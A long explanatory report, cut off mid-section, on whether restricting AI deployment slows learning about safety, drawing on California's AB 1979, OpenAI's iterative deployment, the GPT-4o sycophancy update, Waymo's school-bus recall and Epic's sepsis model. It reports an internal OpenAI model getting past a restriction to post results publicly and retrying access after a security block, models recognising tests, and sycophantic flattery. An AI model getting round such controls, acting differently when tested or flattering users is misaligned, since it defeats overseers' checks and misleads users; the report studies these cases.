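# Whether restricting AI deployment slows learning about AI safety

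## The argument that AI becomes safer by being used

On September 30, 2026, California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1979, a law on artificial intelligence (AI) in health care. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), bars hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI to "independently perform" any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed professional. AI may still advise, for instance by suggesting a diagnosis, as long as a licensed clinician remains able to judge independently. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The nurses' stated reason, in National Nurses United's *A.B. 1979* (2026), a fact sheet on the March version, was that decisions about patient care should stay with licensed professionals. Illinois had already reserved psychotherapy for people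 in 2025.

Under the law, a California hospital can, for example, run an AI system that reads chest X-rays alongside its radiologists and count how often the two disagree. It cannot let the system clear patients and send them home without a radiologist looking at the X-ray. So it will not find out which mistakes get through when nobody is there to catch them, or what patients do with a result that came from a machine alone. The law has exceptions for trainees, paperwork and routine messages, but none for a pilot of an unsupervised system. If California allows such systems in ten years, its hospitals will have had no practice using them without supervision.

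That missing practice is the basis of a wider argument in AI policy that AI systems become safer mainly through deployment, meaning use on real tasks where their outputs have consequences. Supporters argue that real use exposes failures, which developers then fix. A restriction, meaning any rule that keeps AI out of a role or limits how widely people may use it there, may therefore leave the system less reliable when the role finally opens. Opponents answer that research, laboratory tests or the passage of time can provide much of the same knowledge, and that some harms are too grave to learn from.

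### The six premises

Written out in full, the argument needs six claims.

1. Use reveals failures that testing before release misses.
2. Developers turn those failures into lasting fixes.
3. Nothing short of full use gives the same knowledge.
4. A restriction therefore reduces the total amount of learning, instead of moving it to another place or another method.
5. The role will go to AI later anyway, and people will pay for the lost learning then.
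6. The harm done while learning is smaller than the harm that the learning prevents.

Most critics would grant some version of the first claim. The third is much harder to establish. If a hospital could learn nine tenths of what it needs by running the X-ray reader silently in the background, the California law would deprive it of only the last tenth. Even a large loss of learning in California would not establish the fourth claim, because hospitals in other states and countries may use the same product, and a vendor that fixes a fault for one customer can usually fix it for all of them.

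The fifth premise is a forecast. It fails if the restriction is permanent, and it weakens if a quite different system has replaced today's by the time AI is allowed into the role. The sixth compares harms to different people, because early patients suffer from the errors and later patients get most of the benefit. Nearly all of these claims are matters of degree, and almost every restriction reduces learning to some extent, so the useful question is how much a given restriction reduces it.

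The argument is aimed at lawmakers who keep AI out because it is not yet good enough. It does not address some other reasons for restricting AI. For example, someone who thinks a human should be accountable for a diagnosis, whatever the error rates, has no reason to change her mind just because AI improves with use.

### Older versions of the idea

*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, a society can change it cheaply but does not know what harm it will do: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the harm is plain, the technology is too embedded to change without great expense. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. He wanted decisions that people could reverse and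 correct after the technology had spread.

Both sides of the AI dispute can cite Collingridge's dilemma. The early half supports the view that only use reveals a technology's harms, but the late half is a warning that those harms may by then be hard to correct. For example, a hospital that has let its radiologists go may discover a fault in its AI system and have nobody to take the work back. Learning from use is therefore most valuable when people can still undo the change without too much expense or disruption once they find harm.

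The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg described a mechanism for this in *Inside the Black Box* (1982). He distinguished learning by doing, which happens in the factory as workers make more of a product, from learning by using, which starts only when customers have it. His main example was aircraft. Airlines learned how much maintenance an engine needed through long use, and manufacturers could not have worked it out in advance. Some of this knowledge went into the design of later aircraft, while some only changed how airlines ran the ones they had. The same distinction applies to AI, because a hospital can learn when to distrust a system without the developer changing it.

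The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky turned the idea into an argument about regulation. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try a thing until they can show it will do no harm. He argued that such a rule also prevents the small mistakes that teach people to avoid large ones, and gives up whatever safety the new thing would have brought. He accepted prevention in advance where people understand a danger and have a remedy. His preference for trial and error elsewhere depends on the errors staying small enough to recover from, and the sixth premise depends on the same condition.

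### OpenAI's principle and Brundage's objection

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, adopted the idea under the name iterative deployment, which means releasing systems step by step and using what is learned from each release to improve the next. Its paper *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviews the first two years in which outside developers could build applications on GPT-3 and OpenAI's other language models. The paper reports that deployment taught the company "far more than would have been possible through research alone".

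Before releasing GPT-3, OpenAI had focused its misuse research on covert political propaganda. After the release, staff caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. They also found that academic benchmarks often failed to reflect the misuse they were seeing. This is first-hand evidence for the first premise, but it comes from the company that sells the product and includes no estimate of what the same effort would have found without a release.

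Another example from the 2022 paper does not fit the third premise well. OpenAI had limited the length of the text its models could produce because it expected propagandists to want long articles. A pilot study of long-form writing then showed that the limits had little effect on policy violations, so a small trial was enough to correct the mistake. The paper also recommended starting small, and described learning as much as possible at that scale before larger launches. GPT-3 began as a private beta.

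By early March 2025, OpenAI was stating the principle more strongly. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it takes the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental task as well as a person, will arrive gradually rather than in a sudden jump. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AGI were instead to arrive suddenly, OpenAI argues, all developers could do beforehand is practise for that moment, by treating today's weak systems with outsized caution.

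The same statement makes exceptions for unacceptable risks. In those cases, OpenAI expects to test models in secure settings, confine them to trusted users, or release only the tools that a model has produced. It also concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, which qualifies the claim that fixes last. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was blunter in a 2025 interview. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, quote him as accepting that the risks are real while believing that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". The word "only" commits him to something close to the third premise. The three economists disagree. Their preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, recommends letting a regulator require a test on a limited set of users before deciding on wider release. They note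 that Anthropic, a rival developer, voluntarily restricted a release in April 2026, when it held back its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks first.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and the first-listed author of the 2022 statement, objected to how the 2025 statement described GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Fearing misuse, OpenAI at first withheld the full model, then released a partial version, and released the full model some months later. The 2025 statement attributes that caution to the belief in a sudden jump. In posts that appear in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Brundage replied that none of the caution rested on that belief. He wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, so the episode "was 100% consistent" with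 iterative deployment.

If he is right, and the sequence of releases supports him, then holding a system back and learning from it were parts of the same policy in 2019. The feared misuse did not materialise, but nobody could be sure of that beforehand. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, makes this argument in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, where he says the point of going in steps is to test whether a model is harmless while its maker can still switch it off. He supports iterative deployment for present systems, on the condition that developers also use it to work out when to stop. He would allow faster steps where the developer keeps control of the model than where it gives copies away. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that the method works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, but a new AI model may differ a great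 deal from the last.

Brundage also worried about who has to prove danger. He read the 2025 statement as treating concerns as alarmist unless someone produces "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". If the first premise is right and the important failures appear only in use, a critic who must prove the danger before release needs evidence that does not exist yet. Wildavsky had complained of the reverse rule, under which an innovator must prove that something is safe before anyone has tried it. *SB 947* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on automated management, cites a study that leans towards that reverse rule and would make developers and users of predictive AI show that their tools are not harmful.

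### Between no use and full use

A developer or a regulator has several choices short of full deployment.

| Step | What happens | Who is exposed to the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The system works on invented or recorded cases | Nobody |
| Shadow mode (in medicine, a silent trial) | The system runs on live cases while people decide, and its outputs affect nothing | Nobody directly |
| Regulatory sandbox | A regulator supervises trials of a product and sometimes relaxes rules for them | Participants in the trials |
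| Limited pilot | The system does real work with real consequences, under a cap on users, places or time | People inside the cap, and sometimes their neighbours |
| Staged release | The developer widens access in steps and checks the results at each one | A growing group of users and bystanders |
| Full deployment | The system works wherever customers want it | Anyone it affects |

The order is loose, because a sandbox is a legal arrangement and a limited pilot often runs inside one. Guerreiro and colleagues use "beta testing" to mean exposing a system to a limited group of users, which is a limited pilot in these terms. Red-teaming, in which a developer hires experts to look for weaknesses, needs no ordinary users. In internal deployment, a company's own staff use a model for real work before any outside release. This can teach a developer a good deal, and a law like AB 1979, which addresses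 hospitals and clinics, does not restrict it.

Restrictions also differ. A ban keeps AI out of a role. A cap limits the number of users, places or hours. Conditional approval allows a system into a role once it has met a set standard, as in the two-stage scheme that Guerreiro and colleagues propose. A human-role mandate reserves a task or decision for a person but can still let the system contribute. AB 1979 is an example, because it bans AI from unsupervised clinical work but allows it to advise.

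California's Senate Bill 947, which the governor signed on the same day, more clearly requires a human decision. Starting July 1, 2027, the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from disciplining or dismissing an employee based solely on the output of an automated decision system, which is software that issues a score, classification or recommendation. An employer who relies mainly on such a system must have a person corroborate the output using personnel files, witness interviews or similar material. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, the employer may not use it for that decision.

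A rule of this kind could even add to what people learn. A reviewer who rejects an output has found a failure that an automatic dismissal might have hidden. That failure may still go unfixed, because the statute requires the employer to notify the employee but not to tell the vendor.

### Reliability in a role and safety in the wider sense

A system is reliable in a role if it does that job correctly often enough under the job's conditions. Safety in the wider sense covers harm of any kind to anyone, including harm from people who misuse a system that works as designed. A spammer who got GPT-3 to advertise dubious medicines, for example, had a reliable tool. The Assembly committee describes a clear failure of reliability, in which a company's AI cameras scored the driving of its delivery staff and marked them down when other cars cut them off. Use will expose this kind of failure quickly,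 provided the drivers can complain and somebody listens.

Arguments about whether an AI system is safe often cite evidence that it works well. From a million correctly read X-rays, a hospital would learn a lot about how well a system reads X-rays, but nothing about whether the underlying model would help a stranger write malicious software. OpenAI saw some overlap between safety and usefulness in 2022, since customers much preferred models that followed instructions and produced fewer harmful or incorrect outputs. It also acknowledged that users' interests can differ from society's. Fully automated copywriting, for example, may suit the people who publish it but degrade the information everyone else reads. Guerreiro and colleagues similarly distinguish harm to users from harm to third parties, who cannot avoid it by declining the product.

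OpenAI's best examples concern misuse by a large and inventive public. California's law on clinical work prevents people from learning through experience how reliably an AI system performs one professional job when no professional checks it. That is a different question, so OpenAI's findings support the case against such a law by analogy at most. Records from medicine, driving and other fields where AI has already held a fixed role are more direct evidence.

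## What use reveals that testing before release misses

The argument's first premise is that use reveals failures that testing misses, and even some people who want more caution accept it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, describes an "evaluation gap" between how systems score before release and how they perform in the real world. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. The review argues that people use AI systems in too many ways for anyone to design tests for every failure in advance.

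Some of that gap may come from careless testing, which a developer could correct without releasing anything. The case for deployment depends on the part that would remain after careful testing.

### Four ways a test can miss a failure

Test cases differ from real use because testers tend to write or select difficult prompts, while ordinary users mostly ask for other things. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's practice of testing new models on real prompts that once made a model misbehave. They asked whether the results predicted which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after a release. Where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the tests predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Replaying ordinary past conversations through the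 new model predicted it correctly 92% of the time. Difficult prompts are still useful for stress-testing.

The same team describes a failure that OpenAI had not been tracking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The failure turned up in ChatGPT traffic. A later model, GPT-5.4, did the same thing in about 35 of every 100,000 conversations. At that rate, a test of 500 ordinary questions would have roughly a one-in-six chance of including at least one case.

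Once people have a system, they also adapt to it and find uses that its developer did not plan. In 2020, Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, ran on OpenAI's language model. Many users fell in love with their chatbots, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Some wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal tendencies. OpenAI had not trained the model to give therapy. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at the company, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance. Anyone at OpenAI could have run that test earlier, but the users' behaviour gave Krueger the reason to run it.

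Long tasks can reveal failures that short tests miss. If a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something unwanted at each step, a ten-step test would catch it about 1% of the time, but a thousand-step job would go wrong about 63% of the time. Length can also make each step riskier. After the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Psychiatrists at Stanford later helped compare GPT-5 with its predecessor. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but still unable to pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges. Developers can run longer tests, but these take more time, and someone still has to think of realistic tasks for them.

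Finally, models can recognise tests and may behave differently in them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score, called AUROC, is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three large companies scored highest in its family. Williams and colleagues found a wider separation using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the detector. It labelled at least 98.9% of the runs in every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

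A model that recognises a test may not act on that recognition. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can tell a test from real use. The literature review in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) shows that the evidence on behaviour is mixed. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, so the effect is possible. But Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. Recognising a test could also skew results in either direction, since a model might behave well because it expects inspection, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has consequences. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test, which left the developer with less information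 but didn't necessarily mean the model was dangerous.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) provides the best evidence that such failures can get past a developer's tests. The company had built a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, staff saw "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations", and OpenAI paused access.

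When earlier models met a restriction, they stopped and returned to the user, but this model often looked for a way to continue. In one case, its instructions were to report results only on an internal channel, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for public posting. It spent about an hour getting past a restriction that should have prevented it from posting publicly, then followed the benchmark's rules and posted the results on a public site. In another case, it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and kept trying after a security check blocked its first attempt.

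Both cases fit the point about long tasks. In the first, a half-hour test would have ended while the model was still within its limits. OpenAI also observes that each step in a long task can look acceptable even when the outcome is not. Many safety controls judge one action at a time, so they can approve every step of a plan that a person would have rejected.

OpenAI then turned the incidents into new evaluations. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long tasks, and trained this model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole task and can pause it, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. To check the monitoring, staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.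 It restored limited access, and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention.

This account comes from the model's developer, OpenAI, which concludes that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". OpenAI does not report how many incidents there were, how many people used the model or how thorough the older evaluations had been. The public posting happened during an internal benchmark of the model's research skill, not during ordinary work, and the benchmark exposed the safety problem by accident. Still, the basic sequence of events is credible, because a company has little reason to invent a story in which its own model got past its controls. It shows a failure that appeared when the model had long, realistic work to do.

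### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It could also fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update on April 28. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

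Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company looked at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. But no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some of the experts who try each model by hand said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the A/B test liked it.

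OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The New York Times investigation suggests a clearer warning. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a discussion channel about sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team's concern never became a formal finding. In either account, some people inside OpenAI noticed that something was wrong before the public did.

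Before release, OpenAI had treated the problem as a few testers' unease. It learned more once the update was public. Users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". Within about two days, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update.

However, the A/B test also measured real use, and its results were misleading because people enjoy flattery and OpenAI was measuring what they enjoyed. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), the company admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. More users would not have corrected this if OpenAI had kept relying on the same measurements. People's freedom to complain about something OpenAI had not asked them about did help.

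A more serious problem took longer to emerge. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases extended beyond the few days of the April update. One of the first signs came in March 2025, when Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from users who felt that the chatbot understood them in a way no person ever had. OpenAI had an enormous amount of use to learn from, but its investigators had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

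### Unexpected misuse and an eye-screening trial

The misuse of GPT-3 that OpenAI reported in 2022, such as spam for dubious medicines, is weaker evidence because the company gave few figures. OpenAI had not anticipated some of the misuse, and other kinds were more common than it had expected.

Use can therefore reveal how common a problem is, as well as whether it exists. Experts can list many ways to abuse a text generator, but they will find it much harder to predict which ones people will try. OpenAI also explained why academic tests had been little help. Some used multiple-choice questions, although the model was meant to write text, and others used prompts unlike those that real users typed. Better test design could fix both faults, but the company could not so easily use it to predict what spammers would want.

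An older case from medicine shows how a system that works in the laboratory can fit badly into the place where people use it. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. The visits took place over eight months, according to *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020).

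The software was designed to reject photographs that were too poor to read safely. In clinics where nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing the pictures. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in two hours.

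The software was working as designed, so a larger set of clear photographs would not have exposed the problem. The researchers changed the study's rules so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images and the patient's records before anyone had to travel. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a clinical trial of this kind of software, found that the software could perform about as well as retina specialists in community screening in Thailand. When the software reported disease, it was right 79.2% of the time, against 75.6% for the specialists. The paper still warned that a large programme must take account of local conditions and working practices.

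### Failures that somebody had foreseen

Critics can answer that many of these failures were predictable, so the fault lay in the testing. For the GPT-4o update, they are largely right. A researcher had identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for its models contained a section against sycophancy. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, he writes that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests". People at the company had also raised doubts about the update before its release.

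Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users from chatbots trained to keep them coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." In Thailand, the researchers could have learned about the lighting and the internet connections by visiting the clinics with a camera and a laptop, without giving any patient a result from the software.

NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that companies should keep new products in the laboratory "until they are fully tested and made safe". It quotes the opposite view from Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, who said in 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab."

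NYU Stern's rule is hard to apply because it is hard to decide when testing is full. Developers can foresee many possible failures, most of which will never matter much. OpenAI could have guessed that a model built for persistence would also persist against restrictions, but it still needed long and realistic enough tasks to observe this. Adler himself asks what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one, which is a fair question because a test for a fault can still miss it.

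But Mehdi's answer also assumes too much, because a developer can put a system in front of people without putting it on the market. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a study that did this by recruiting volunteers. The chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab, but the study found that volunteers got worse results from them than from a Google search because of how they prompted the chatbots. Similarly, Williams and colleagues found that an automated check of replayed conversations would have exposed the browser-as-calculator habit before GPT-5.1 came out. That method needs a record of earlier use, however, so it only partly shows that testing can work without deployment.

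### How much use was needed

The other objection is that use does reveal failures, but limited use may be enough. The failures of OpenAI's long-running model came to light before any public release, while a limited group inside one company was using it under monitoring and access could be stopped at once. This supports taking small steps, but gives little support to the claim that a developer must release a model widely to learn. The Thai study was also small. Its patients had agreed to close observation and medical supervision, and Beede recommends evaluating a technology in clinics before deploying it widely.

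The GPT-4o update is the best counterexample, since it looked ready in a small trial and the full release showed within days that it wasn't. But the trial failed because of what OpenAI measured. OpenAI later said it would sometimes add an "alpha" stage for volunteers to give direct feedback before launch. It also promised to let qualitative concerns block a release even when the numbers look good. If it had followed those rules in April, the testers' unease might have been enough to block the update.

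Wide use can reveal failures too rare to show up in a small trial, because it involves far more conversations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in every 10 million conversations. A sample of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including even one case. Hundreds of millions of conversations would almost certainly include some, but by then the catastrophe would have happened to real people. Deliberate stress tests are therefore a better first resort for rare, severe failures, at least when testers have some idea of what to provoke.

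The premise therefore holds in a modest form. Tests on their own are an unreliable guide to how often a system will fail, and they can miss problems that arise only from its users, its surroundings or how long it works. These cases don't show what share of failures careful testing would have caught, because nobody compared a thorough programme of tests with a release. They also don't show that finding the failures required unrestricted use. A California hospital has good reason to distrust a vendor's accuracy figures until it has seen how the system reads X-rays taken on the hospital's own machines. Assembly Bill 1979 allows the hospital to collect that evidence, as long as a radiologist still makes the decision.

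## When failures in use lead to safer systems, and when they do not

Finding a failure does not guarantee a lasting fix. GPT-5.4, for example, still used its web browser as a calculator, as GPT-5.1 had. The argument's second premise, that developers turn failures into lasting fixes, holds only if four conditions are met.

1. Visibility: someone can tell that the system failed.
2. Reporting: whoever notices tells a person who can act on it.
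3. Repair: someone has both the means and a reason to fix the fault.
4. Carry-over: the fix survives into the next version and reaches other operators with the same problem.

If one of these is missing, the failure harms people and does little to make systems safer. Driverless cars are the best case for checking this, because they have done one fixed job on public roads for years, and US regulators publish records of their crashes and recalls.

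### A low crash rate is not a falling one

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes the most detailed figures. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company estimates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Most of the researchers who developed the estimation method, including Kusano and Scanlon, work for Waymo, though they have published it in peer-reviewed journals. Deaths are still too rare for Waymo to compare them separately.

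Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the study, but Waymo collaborated on it.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of crashes from 2021 to 2024, led by Eric Teoh. His team removed duplicate records and bumps too small for most people to report to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In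 Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, at least where they operate, but that doesn't show that being in use has made them safer. Waymo says it designed the system to avoid speeding, impaired driving and distraction, which cause many fatal crashes. A car that avoids all three might be safer than the average driver on its first day.

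A failure rate that falls over time would be evidence of learning. Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer* reports an early set of Waymo's figures, and a worked example on the company's current page gives a later figure.

| Driverless miles so far | Crashes in which any airbag opened, against human drivers | Injury crashes, against human drivers |
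|---|---|---|
| About 22 million (Highways News) | 84% fewer | 73% fewer |
| 71.1 million (Waymo, worked example) | 71% fewer | Not given |
| 271.3 million (Waymo, June 2026) | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

The injury figures suggest some improvement. If the two editions were comparable, Waymo's rate would have fallen from 27% of the human rate in the first 22 million miles to about 17% in the miles since. The airbag figures are harder to interpret. The worked example has 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, and the total by June 2026 was about 79, so the rate in the later miles was less than half the earlier one. But the oldest edition already reported a reduction of 84%, which would mean the cars got worse and then better. Changes in Waymo's method or its mix of cities may explain part of this.

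Results by software version would help more, but Waymo doesn't publish them. It pools all its releases because, it says, smaller groups would give weaker statistics. That is a fair reason, but pooling leaves open whether the software has become safer. Jang treats each release as a sudden change in risk and finds that, even with 648 crashes and about 116 million miles, the data for any one version in one place and period are still sparse.

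Even if Waymo's crash rate fell, something other than learning from use could explain the drop. Waymo has changed its sensors, hardware and routes over the years, machine learning has improved everywhere, and the company also trains and tests in simulation. Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for the parts of a city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day, and people crash more often late at night. Following a single fault is a more informative way to see whether use led to a fix.

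### Waymo and the school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classed a waiting Waymo as an obstruction and moved it.

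The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, engineers found the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected cars had a fix by November 17. The formal recall followed in December. Two months from wide release to repair is quick for a car defect. Waymo could fix the cars that quickly because it owns all of them and updates them remotely, which is also how the fault spread through the fleet.

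The failure was unusually easy to see because school buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that film drivers who pass them illegally. On November 24, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In one of them, a student was still crossing the road. No car hit anyone, so without the cameras most of these incidents would have left no record outside Waymo.

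They would also have fallen outside the federal reporting rule, which covers crashes. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason for opening the investigation that October. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), by contrast, lists a mandatory crash report as the trigger, and the agency opened its investigation within five days.

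The violations continued after the fix. Austin's count reached 20 by December 1, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), and 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The pace was slower than in the autumn, though the period included the Christmas holidays.

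There was probably more than one fault. Waymo's recall report links 12 citations to the August release, but Austin alone had 19 incidents. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards, a period that began three months before that release.

At least one later case had a human cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped correctly on January 12 and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles, driven by people, also passed the bus during that stop. A software update to the car's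 driving could not have corrected the assistant's answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and the citation record is hard to interpret without knowing how many school buses the cars met. Waymo says they meet thousands a week.

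The Austin district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children. The company refused, according to the district. A pause of a few hours a day would have given Waymo less experience with buses, but the company could still have recorded how their lights flash without sending driverless cars past boarding children. A spokesperson told The Independent that Waymo and the district had worked together to collect data on the buses' light patterns.

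### The sepsis alarm that nobody was checking

Hospitals have few equivalents of the cameras in Austin. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it before an outside team published a large test. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

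At the alert setting tested, Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it flagged 18% of all hospital stays. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model to their own patients before relying on it.

The sepsis model was used on enough patients, but the cases it missed were hard to notice. When it missed one, a doctor usually diagnosed the patient in the ordinary way, or diagnosed her late, which also happens without a model. Nothing in her treatment showed that the model should have raised an alarm. False alarms were easier to notice, but staff can get used to ignoring them. To find the missed cases, someone had to decide what counted as sepsis, go back through the records and compare them with the model's scores.

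Epic reworked the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. The years of use did contribute to a better product, but only after researchers had done a study that could have been done much earlier. Similarly, a missed fracture in an X-ray that no radiologist reads would stay hidden at least until the patient came back in pain.

### What Cruise left out, and why pilots report

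Even when a company knows about a failure, the people who need to know may not find out. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

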